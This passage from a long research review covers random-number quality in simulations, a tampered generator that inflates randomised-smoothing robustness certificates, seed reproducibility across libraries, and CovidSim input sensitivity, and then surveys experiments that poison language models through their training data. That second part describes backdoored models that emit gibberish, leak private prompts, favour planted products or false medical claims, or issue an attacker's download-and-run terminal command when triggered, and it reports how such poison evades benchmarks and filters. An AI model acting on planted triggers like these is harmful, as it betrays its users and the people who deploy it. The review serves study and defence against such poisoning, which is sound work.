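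Other tests did not detect the fault. *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers* (Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues, 1993) reports extensive statistical, visual and bit-level tests on several generators, including two from the 1992 study. The tests found no evidence of the bit-level correlations that Ferrenberg's team had suggested as the cause.

Coddington disputes that the 1992 generators were ever good. Marsaglia, an authority on generators, had already criticised R250's family, and nobody had published tests of the other newer design. But Coddington's own experiments support the main point, because many widely used generators that did well in standard tests gave wrong energies or specific heats. Coddington ran each generator 25 times, with up to 50 million sweeps of a 16 × 16 grid per run. Which generators failed depended on the simulation algorithm. Those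 that combine two earlier numbers, as R250 does, did worst with the Wolff algorithm, while linear congruential generators did worst with the older Metropolis algorithm, which updates one spin at a time.

Avoiding cluster algorithms does not fully solve the problem either. *Errors in Monte Carlo simulations using shift register random number generators* describes a 20% asymmetry in the results of a related model, simulated using single-spin updates and a generator from R250's family.

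Extra computing makes errors from a flawed random number generator more misleading, because the error bars shrink while the bias stays. Coddington found that C's default 32-bit generator passed at a million sweeps per run but failed at ten million, when each run used about as many numbers as the generator produces before repeating. Skipping numbers may not help. *Random numbers for large scale distributed Monte Carlo simulations* reports that using only every second, fourth or eighth number from R250 still gave bad results, because those numbers obey the same rule as the full sequence.

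Ferrenberg's team concluded that researchers must test each algorithm together with the random number generator it will use. This test requires a problem with a known answer, but people mostly run simulations because they don't know the answer. The best available substitute is usually to test a simplified case or repeat the simulation with an unrelated generator.

### Seven generators on four tasks

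These failures came from high-precision physics, and most users of random numbers need far less precision. A few months after his BigCrush tests, Antunes published a study of how random-number quality affects results in more ordinary work. He ran four programs with seven generators, 30 times each. Three of the generators were linear congruential, and the worst of those uses RANDU's constants. The programs were an epidemic model that simulates individual people, two neural networks that recognise handwritten digits (one in Python with the NumPy library, the other in C++), and a control task called CartPole. In CartPole, a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart and scores a point for every time step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500.

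| Generator | Reported test failures | Epidemic peaks | Accuracy, NumPy network | CartPole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst linear congruential | 125 of 144 in Crush | Shifted | 94.4% | 9 |
| Middle linear congruential | 21 in Crush | Normal | about 97.4% | about 72 |
| Best linear congruential | 5 in Crush, 7 in BigCrush | Normal | about 97.4% | about 72 |
| Mersenne Twister | 2 in BigCrush | Normal | about 97.4% | 285–328 |
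| PCG and Philox | None | Normal | about 97.4% | 285–328 |
| C's rand() | Not given | Normal | about 97.4% | 285–328 |

The worst generator changed the height and timing of the epidemic's peak. The choice of generator accounted for about 30% of the variation in peak height and 66% of the variation in timing, almost entirely because of that one generator. A health authority relying on the shifted curves could have planned for the wrong week. Antunes also cites an earlier study of molecular simulations in which a standard linear congruential generator inflated the average volume of methanol by up to 24%.

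In the C++ network, the choice of generator had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Average accuracies ranged from 79.5% to 86.7% between generators, but individual runs varied so much that even this seven-point spread could be chance. A three-point loss like the one in the NumPy network could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

Antunes concludes that above a certain quality the choice of generator rarely matters, and that a generator's test performance matters but its family does not. The results from the epidemic model and the NumPy network support this. The CartPole results fit less well. The best linear congruential generator failed far fewer tests than the middle one but scored the same, and both did much worse than the Mersenne Twister, which also fails some tests. The problem seems to lie in linear congruential generators themselves, or in how the program seeded them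 or used their output. An experiment that varied the seeding and kept the generator fixed could settle this.

For neural networks, the seed can matter about as much as the generator. In one study that Antunes describes, a researcher trained image classifiers with up to 10,000 different seeds. Most seeds gave similar accuracy, but a few were extreme outliers, and the gap between the best and worst approached two percentage points.

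### Quantum random numbers

*Effects of the entropy source on Monte Carlo simulations* (Lebedev, Möslein and colleagues, 2024) reports that truly random numbers do better than good pseudorandom generators. The random numbers came from a device that sends light through a beam splitter and turns the unpredictable paths of photons into bits. One of the five authors works for Quantum Dice, which developed the device, and the paper discloses this.

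They estimated π in two ways. In the first, they scattered points in a square and measured the share that landed inside a quarter circle, which should be π/4. In the second, they simulated dropping a needle on a floor with parallel lines and counted how often it crossed one, which should happen with probability 2/π. Each estimate used 100,000 points or needles, and they averaged millions of estimates. For the needle method, they report errors up to 1.89 times smaller with quantum random numbers than with a conventional generator designed for parallel computing. Where they had run far more estimates than necessary, quantum random numbers matched the conventional generator's accuracy with about an eighth of the estimates.

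The gains are hard to interpret because even perfect random numbers would not give exactly π in these tests. The needle method estimates π as 2 divided by the observed share of crossings, and dividing by a noisy number raises the average. Lebedev and colleagues put the excess at about 1.8 divided by the number of needles, which here is 0.000018, or about 0.0024 standard deviations of a single estimate. The errors of both generators levelled off at roughly 0.002 standard deviations, which is about the error a perfect generator would have. Below that level, a smaller error does not indicate better random numbers. Lebedev and colleagues acknowledge that the average does not converge to π, but argue that comparing the two sources under identical conditions is still fair.

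The quarter-circle test, which checks whether half of the estimates lie above π, has a similar flaw. Each estimate is a count multiplied by 0.00004, so the estimates take only discrete values and cannot split evenly around π. With truly random points, about 50.13% of the estimates would lie above π. The test rejected the Mersenne Twister after more than a million estimates and had not rejected the quantum numbers after 2.8 million. With that many estimates, it would reject a perfect generator more often than not.

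Like numbers from any physical source, quantum random numbers must also be stored if a simulation is to be repeated exactly. Repeating a single set of these π estimates would require about 12.8 tebibytes of storage. For most simulations, a conventional generator that passes BigCrush seems the better choice.

### Tampered randomness

The generators discussed so far were flawed by accident. The theoretical work on backdoors showed that a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor by tampering only with random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) carried out a different attack, on the random numbers that a Monte Carlo method uses to certify that a classifier is robust.

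The certificate protects against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that make a classifier give a wrong label. The method, called randomised smoothing, works as follows for a photograph:

1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random noise from a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and find the most common label.
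3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability of that label, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, certify a radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

No change smaller than R, measured over all the pixels together, can alter the most common label. With σ = 0.25, a bound of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a bound of 99% gives 0.58. The proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed. If it isn't, the program still prints a radius, but the guarantee no longer holds.

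Dahiya and colleagues altered the generator that supplied the noise, then certified 500 small photographs. The most extreme version of the attack made the certified radius up to 81 times too large. This maximum comes from a single image and probably exaggerates the typical danger, because the true radius is close to zero when p is close to one half. Raising p from 50.5% to 84.5%, for example, multiplies the radius by 81. The radius was at least 1.5 times too large for 28% of the images whose label the attack left unchanged, which is a more informative figure. Earlier work on a different set of images found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the true radius 17% of the time, and within twice the radius 53% of the time.

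NIST's standard randomness tests can detect the attack on long sequences, although Dahiya and colleagues say that they fail to detect it. The version responsible for the factor of 81 failed NIST's simplest test, which counts ones and zeros, in all 1,000 trials on sequences of a million bits. Two milder versions, which overstated the radius by at most 18 and 6 times, also failed at that length, but detection was reliable only above about 100,000 bits. NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for the tests that caught them, so someone who tested sequences of that length would have missed both.

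One result looks wrong. The unaltered Mersenne Twister also failed the count of ones and zeros in every trial, which is hard to reconcile with its passing nearly all of BigCrush. The cause may be the way the researchers wrote its numbers to the test file.

Testing the noise itself worked better than testing the raw bits. A standard normality test on 5,000 draws caught seven of the eight altered generators that Dahiya and colleagues tried it on. It missed only the one that overstated the radius by at most 6 times. They recommend checking the distribution a program actually uses, with around 100,000 draws. They also note that NIST's full suite takes hours, so nobody can run it continuously while a model is working.

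An attacker needs access to the random number generator through the software, the hardware or a cloud service. Such access is hard to get, but there is a precedent. The US National Security Agency placed a weakened generator in a cryptographic standard, and a widely used security library made it the default.

### The same generator in different libraries

Software can also change random numbers without anyone intending it. Researchers commonly publish a seed so that others can repeat their runs, but each library has its own way of turning a seed into the generator's internal state, so the same seed can produce different numbers in different libraries. The state is the full set of numbers from which the generator computes its next output. For the Mersenne Twister, it consists of 624 integers and a position marker. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible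 Randomness*, asked whether copying the entire state between libraries would solve the problem.

This solved part of the problem. The table gives the first decimal number that each version of the Mersenne Twister produced, starting either from the seed 42 or from the state that the original program derives from that seed.

| Version | From the seed | From the full state |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.37454 | 0.37454 |
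| Python's built-in library | 0.63943 | 0.37454 |
| NumPy, older interface | 0.37454 | 0.37454 |
| NumPy, newer interface | 0.54199 | 0.37454 |
| PyTorch | 0.88227 | 0.88227 |

PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training neural networks, starts from the same integer as the original program, 1,608,637,542. The original divides it by 2³² to get 0.37454. PyTorch keeps only the last 24 of its 32 binary digits, which form the number 14,802,022, and divides by 2²⁴ to get 0.88227. Both methods are valid, but no choice of seed or state will make them agree. PyTorch also uses two generated numbers for each random integer it returns, so it seems to skip every other number. Users can recover the skipped numbers by requesting integers twice as long and splitting each in half.

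Philox, which PyTorch uses on graphics processors, causes more trouble. It scrambles a counter with a key to produce four numbers, then advances the counter and repeats, rather than computing each number from the last. This suits graphics processors because thousands of parallel threads can each work from a different counter value. Bertrand and colleagues found that PyTorch lets users set the key and half of the counter, and reserves the other half for managing threads. Each thread computes four numbers but returns only one.

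As a result, the numbers depend on how a program groups its requests. In the scheme Bertrand and colleagues describe, a request for five numbers starts five threads, and a further request for three starts three threads with the main counter advanced by one step. A single request for eight gives the same first five numbers but a different last three. They found no way to recover the original Philox sequence in PyTorch without changing its source code, but they did find workarounds for Philox in NumPy and TensorFlow.

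Bertrand and colleagues say that such departures may reduce a generator's statistical quality, but they did not test this. The BigCrush results suggest that any loss is small, at least for the Mersenne Twister, since PyTorch's version failed about as many tests as the original.

Repeating someone else's run is the main difficulty. A person who has the data, the code, the seed and the generator's full state may still get different starting weights and a different order of examples after moving the program to another library. The resulting model will then differ from the published one even though nobody has altered anything, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering unless both runs used the same software. This limits any attempt to check training by re-running it. Researchers who want exact repeats should record library versions and hardware along with the seed. Others can train several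 times with different seeds and check whether the published result falls within the normal spread.

### The inputs to CovidSim

CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, had a similar repeatability problem. Its projections helped persuade the British government in March 2020 to try to suppress the coronavirus. A team led by University College London and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, later re-ran the original code. They reproduced the published results exactly on one cloud service but not on a Linux machine.

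The team was mainly interested in CovidSim's 940 input parameters, such as the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. CWI (2021) notes that predictions from computer models often lack error bars, although experimental scientists routinely report them. The team set out to provide error bars by treating the parameters as uncertain and measuring how much the predicted number of deaths varied.

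CovidSim has 940 inputs, too many to vary at once. Many were irrelevant to Covid, such as settings for vaccination, and CovidSim's developers advised on which to leave out. The team examined 60 in preliminary experiments and kept the 19 that affected the output most. It gave each input a range based on data or expert opinion, and treated every value in the range as equally likely. Testing every combination of just three values for each input would take 3¹⁹ runs, over a billion, so the team used an adaptive method that starts from a single central point and adds runs for the inputs, or combinations of inputs, that turn out to matter. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, which differed in how fast the virus spread and in how many intensive-care cases would trigger restrictions.

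To compare input and output uncertainty, the team divided each quantity's standard deviation by its mean and averaged the results. This relative uncertainty averaged 0.195 for the inputs. It was 0.610 for predicted deaths in the first scenario and 0.387 in the second, so the model amplified the uncertainty about threefold and twofold, respectively. The original report gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the first scenario. With uncertain inputs, the average prediction was almost twice that, and outcomes five or six times as high were possible, though unlikely.

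The team then used Sobol indices to find out which inputs were responsible. The index of an input is the share of the output's variance that comes from that input alone:

Sobol index of input i = variance of (average output for a given value of input i) ÷ total variance of the output

In principle, one can compute an input's sensitivity index by fixing that input at some value, averaging the output over all the other inputs, and repeating this for every value of the fixed input. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the output. In the cable example, the safety margin is strength minus load. If strength has a standard deviation of 10 kilonewtons and load one of 20, the margin's variance is 100 + 400 = 500, so the indices are 100/500 = 0.2 for strength and 400/500 = 0.8 for load.

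The indices add up to 1 in that example because each input acts separately, but they add up to less when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, a longer delay before sick people isolate does more harm if people have many contacts. In CovidSim the 19 individual indices added up to slightly less than 0.8 in the first scenario and about 0.9 in the second, and interactions between inputs accounted for the rest.

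Three inputs explained about half of the variance in the first scenario and two thirds in the second: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before case isolation starts, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The last two depend on policy and behaviour, so in March 2020 there was little data to estimate them from.

Anyone checking a simulation's inputs can therefore put most of their effort into a few numbers, but somebody who wanted to shift the forecast would also need to alter only a few.

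Accounting for uncertain inputs did not make the forecasts accurate. Recorded deaths in Britain were well above the predicted range in the first scenario, and the second scenario fitted better but still poorly. In both, the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, probably because the real one had started earlier than the modellers assumed. The original report did not aim to forecast the exact death toll, but the mismatch shows that a forecast can miss the real outcome even with correct error bars for 19 inputs, if the scenario or the structure of the model is wrong.

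Sobol indices also depend on the ranges the researchers choose for the inputs. An engineer who believes the cable gauge is accurate to within 1 kilonewton will give its bias a narrow range and find an index close to zero. If the gauge actually reads 10 kilonewtons high, that neglected bias accounts for the difference between a 1.7% and a 7.9% chance of failure.

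## Experiments that poison language models on purpose

Earlier research on pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. If attackers do need a fixed percentage, larger models are safer, because they train on more data. For Olmo 3, with as many as 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, or several million web pages. Researchers who poison their own models can test the assumption, because they know exactly what they added and can train a clean model for comparison.

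### Which behaviours survive post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poison in the pretraining data still affects the finished chatbot. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned conversations between a user and an assistant. They then post-trained every model on clean data, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested four attacks, each on a separate set of models.

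| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except at 604 million parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | None measurable |
| Favouring one product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the planted answer |

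The planted bias is the most worrying of these for ordinary users because it can affect anyone who asks about the topic. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 product preferences and 50 false comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. They wrote 50 questions for each, used 40 in the poison and kept 10 for testing. They counted the attack as successful on a test question if the model assigned the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. This measure is sensitive, but a model can assign the planted answer a higher probability without ever writing it.

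We can learn little about safety training from the failure with harmful requests, because even before post-training the poisoned models could not reliably produce a coherent harmful answer, so there was no working backdoor to remove. They had trained on only about 5% of the data used for the original OLMo models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behaviour needs more poisoned examples than the others, and a more capable model might learn it.

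The team also tested lower poison rates for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was still clearly effective after post-training. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the share and the amount of poison fell together, and the experiment could not show which mattered.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues, whose institutions include the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The main runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient use of computing power, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes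 with half and double the number of tokens per parameter. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

The poisoning was again meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. To test this, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

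The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked equally well in both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller in the larger one.

More clean data might dilute the poison, while larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could be cancelling out. The runs with half and double the data help to separate them, because they vary the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. This variation made little difference, so dilution seems weak in this range, probably because the trigger appears in no clean document and the model never learns a normal response to it from the clean data.

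A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues resumed training from a copy its developers had saved halfway through and published, and planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The examples were less effective when many fell in the same batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights. The team suggests that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour.

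The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a small dataset. Here Souly and colleagues did get a model to comply with harmful requests by poisoning its data. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could already write coherent answers. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The formula they fitted to these results gives an 80% success rate with about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and 34 among 100,000, though they warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

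The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant only when the training settings are fixed. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for 80% success at all three dataset sizes. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, changed the number needed from 20 to 90. An outside attacker usually can't see or choose the learning rate.

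Later training can also weaken a backdoor. The German backdoor in Pythia faded slowly when pretraining continued on clean text. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, almost eliminated the backdoor. This training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer who does not know what an attacker planted may be unable to do that.

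The main experiment shows that a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour in a pretrained model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive realistic post-training. They chose gibberish as the output because it is easy to measure during pretraining, but it is also fairly harmless. The largest run was small by current standards, since Olmo 3's pretraining used more than 20 times as many tokens.

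### Agents that run an attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour. Their models became agents that turn a user's request into a terminal command. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time, so they would not have to decide what harm to cause when they planted the poison.

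The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison. Post-training used only clean data. The models learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and then through reinforcement learning, in which they attempted terminal tasks and a program rewarded correct solutions.

One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which users at that company could supply by mentioning one of their own files. The backdoor also worked on paths that did not appear in the poisoned data.

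The headline results count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the attacker's command, which makes rare outputs look common. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of producing the command, about 48% of prompts would count as successes. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is appropriate because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and an attacker may need only one success. For a user who makes a request once, the rate per attempt is more relevant.

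| Parameters | File path, at least once in 32 | Range over three seeds | File path, per attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Even by the stricter measure, the largest agent issued the attacker's command about half the time when a request contained the file path. The averages rise steadily with model size, but results vary so much between seeds that one 0.6-billion-parameter model scored higher than one 1.7-billion-parameter model.

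Clean post-training taught the models to act as agents but did not remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file path, the success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had averaged only 30.2% straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests.

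The poisoning did not show up in ordinary benchmark scores. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they got the first word of a terminal command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

All these figures come from poison that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might. Poison that imitated conversations with an agent was much less effective, at 3.2% for the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns something like a fact from the prose, which later training doesn't correct, whereas training on clean conversations can overwrite what the model learned from imitated ones. A filter for suspicious chat transcripts would miss the more effective poison.

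The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the team tested them on different tasks. The requests with file paths asked for help setting up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the team excluded download and installation requests, since these could set off the behaviour by themselves. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests. Poisoned models almost never issued the command on the rare-string tasks once the team removed the trigger, and clean models never did. But Hu and colleagues do not report testing the poisoned models on the same setup requests with another company's path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company name.

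### Documents, tokens and shares

Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts of poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training data, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This was a single run, and another with 20 times as many poisoned documents reached only 0.8%. Neither agent issued the command when the trigger was removed. However, some of the models with 0.1% poison did so on up to 1% of prompts without any trigger, so 1.4% is weak evidence of a working backdoor.

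With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded at any size the team tried. Souly and colleagues' result appears to contradict this, but comparing tokens is fairer than comparing documents, because the documents were of very different lengths. Those in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as in the gibberish experiment.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poison tokens | Poison rate | Result |
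|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 168,000 | 0.00006% | Failed |
| Same | Gibberish | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked, before post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to 7 billion | Gibberish | 1 million | 0.001% | Worked, after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | Attacker's command | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts |
| Same | Attacker's command | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% of prompts |
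| Same | Attacker's command | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% of prompts |

In both studies, a few hundred thousand to a million poisoned tokens were enough to produce gibberish, although the poison rates differed by a factor of six. For the attacker's command, a similar number of tokens did almost nothing, and even 100 million gave an unreliable backdoor with the rare string. The "250 documents" result is therefore not a general threshold for poisoning a model. The amount needed seems to depend on what the model has to learn, and perhaps on how much post-training follows.

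Nobody has yet shown that a fixed number of documents is enough for the more complex behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained models of all three sizes on 50,000 documents with the rare string, plus a different amount of clean data for each size. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. That pattern fits neither a fixed number nor a fixed share, and with one seed per size it could easily be noise.

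### Does size make a model more vulnerable?

A few months before the agent experiment, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) reported what looks like the opposite effect of size in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They tested whether promotional comments on web pages could bias a model. Using three of the company pairs from the study by Zhang and colleagues, such as Boeing and Airbus, they trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with poison that favoured one company. They then trained the models on clean example answers and measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

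The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that score at a poison rate of 0.1%, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before post-training | After post-training | Part of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

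Model size made almost no difference to the bias before post-training, but the larger models kept much less of it afterwards. Each pair of companies had 20 test questions, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but the decline from 7.4 points is probably real.

These results can both be right because Hu and colleagues checked whether a specific command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, while Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two sentences. A command can become more common in one kind of situation without any change in the model's general preferences. The model sizes also hardly overlap. Most of the decline in the bias happened below 1 billion parameters, and the sharpest rise in the command's success came above that.

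The training data also differed. Every agent model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens and the same amount of poison. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so their largest model received 20 times as much poison as their smallest but still kept less of the bias.

The test format may explain part of the loss. Graf and colleagues asked their questions in the same format as the poisoned data before post-training, but in the finished model's chat format afterwards. A bias tied to the old format would seem to have disappeared, even if it was still there.

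A comparison with Zhang and colleagues is more puzzling, because they measured bias in nearly the same way. In their experiment, the bias persisted through two stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size. Their 100 comparisons seem to have shared a budget of 100 million poison tokens, or about a million each, whereas the largest model in the newer study was trained on about 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies. Variety may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 different questions in all, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 texts per pair. At this poison rate, each of those texts must have appeared more than a thousand times even in the smallest model's data. The post-training data also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

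The lower poison rates in the same study give some evidence on whether bias depends on the number of poison tokens or their share of the training data. At a rate of 0.01%, the 150-million-parameter model trained on about 600,000 poison tokens and had a bias of 16.0 points before post-training. At 0.001%, the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 520,000 and had a bias of 11.2 points. The two biases should be about equal if only the number of tokens mattered, while the larger model's should be close to the smaller model's 4.7 points at 0.001% if only the share mattered. The larger model's bias fell between 4.7 and 16.0 points, so clean data about a topic probably dilutes a bias. This makes sense for well-known companies, which appear often in clean documents, unlike a made-up trigger.

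Most fine-tuning studies find that larger models are more vulnerable. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on ordinary instructions plus a few toxic answers to prompts in African American Vernacular English. The models became more toxic towards prompts in that dialect, while prompts in standard English were comparatively unaffected. The effect was stronger in the larger model. In the smaller model, toxicity rose markedly at a poison rate of 1%, or 40 of about 4,000 examples. Results from two sizes in one family are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

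### False medical claims

Most of these experiments used poison that a careful reader would find odd, but false medical advice can look like any other article. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. They replaced a small part of its text with medical misinformation and trained models on the result.

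Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York. Gibberish survived post-training at the same share in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but this attack needs no trigger. A patient could receive false advice simply by asking about a condition covered by the poisoned data. Alber and colleagues found that the corrupted models still matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have had no reason to reject them.

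The team attacked some medical concepts and left others alone as a control, so it could look for harm beyond the poisoned topics. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts how often each concept appears in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. The theoretical work and the dilution in the company experiment both suggest that rarely discussed topics are easier to poison, so these drugs may be easier targets.

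### Teaching a behaviour that is not in the data

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, though neither appeared anywhere in the training text. Searching a fully open model's training data for a suspicious phrase can therefore turn up nothing even when somebody has planted a behaviour through that data.

The researchers first calculated the direction in which training on the secret prompt and response would push the model's weights. They then used an optimisation program to find other token sequences that push the weights in nearly the same direction. A model that trains on enough of these sequences becomes more likely to give the secret response, even though the response is not in its training data.

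The team trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, with less than 0.005% poison. They tested each model by giving it the secret prompt and checking whether each token of the secret response was among its most likely next tokens. They had chosen the response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so each token had only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in an unpoisoned model's top 20. The probability of matching the largest model's result by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. Larger models were again more sensitive to the poison, which did not noticeably change scores on ordinary benchmarks.

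Bouaziz and colleagues developed this technique so that the owner of a dataset could plant a secret in it before publishing and later check whether a model had trained on it. The same technique could in principle plant something harmful, but it is a difficult way to attack a model. The attacker must first train a similar model, and the researchers assumed that they knew the target's architecture and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They showed that the poison works across model sizes, but not across tokenizers. The poisoned text is also an obvious jumble of words, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. It is unknown whether the secret survives post-training.

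The result means that searching an open dataset for the unwanted output can't rule out a backdoor. Auditors can still look for text that seems out of place, at least until somebody finds a way to make such poison read naturally.

### Real attackers

All these teams put their poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish it and hope that a crawler collects it and that it passes the developer's filters, which may happen in only a small fraction of attempts. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Hu and colleagues followed the poison from the training data to a working agent, but they also did not test whether it would get from the web into the dataset.

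The agent tests also stopped before any harm. The team checked whether the attacker's command appeared in the model's output, and another model judged that 98.5% of the commands in the file-path tests would have worked as written. The 92.7% therefore measures how often the model produced the command. The rate of successful break-ins would depend on the software around the model, since a company could run its agent in an isolated environment or require a person to approve downloads.

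Researchers know the trigger and have a clean model for comparison. An attacker may wait months to find out whether a model includes the poison, and learns little from a failed attempt about what went wrong. But attackers can choose behaviours that are hard to measure. Hu and colleagues mention a coding agent that inserts subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits. They do not know whether pretraining poison could plant this behaviour, because their own backdoor only had to reproduce a fixed command. A negative laboratory result does not rule out an attack, since a determined attacker could try more designs than a research team can test.

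Training experiments cannot reveal how many people are trying to poison models or what they want, but developers could at least answer the question of scale. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and measure which remain in the finished model.

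## Measurements of the public web and open datasets

Researchers can estimate how likely poisoned data is to get from a web page into a training set by studying real pages and published datasets, without training a model. Similar measurements also reveal faults that nobody planted, such as wrong labels and missing licences.

### Links that change after somebody checks them

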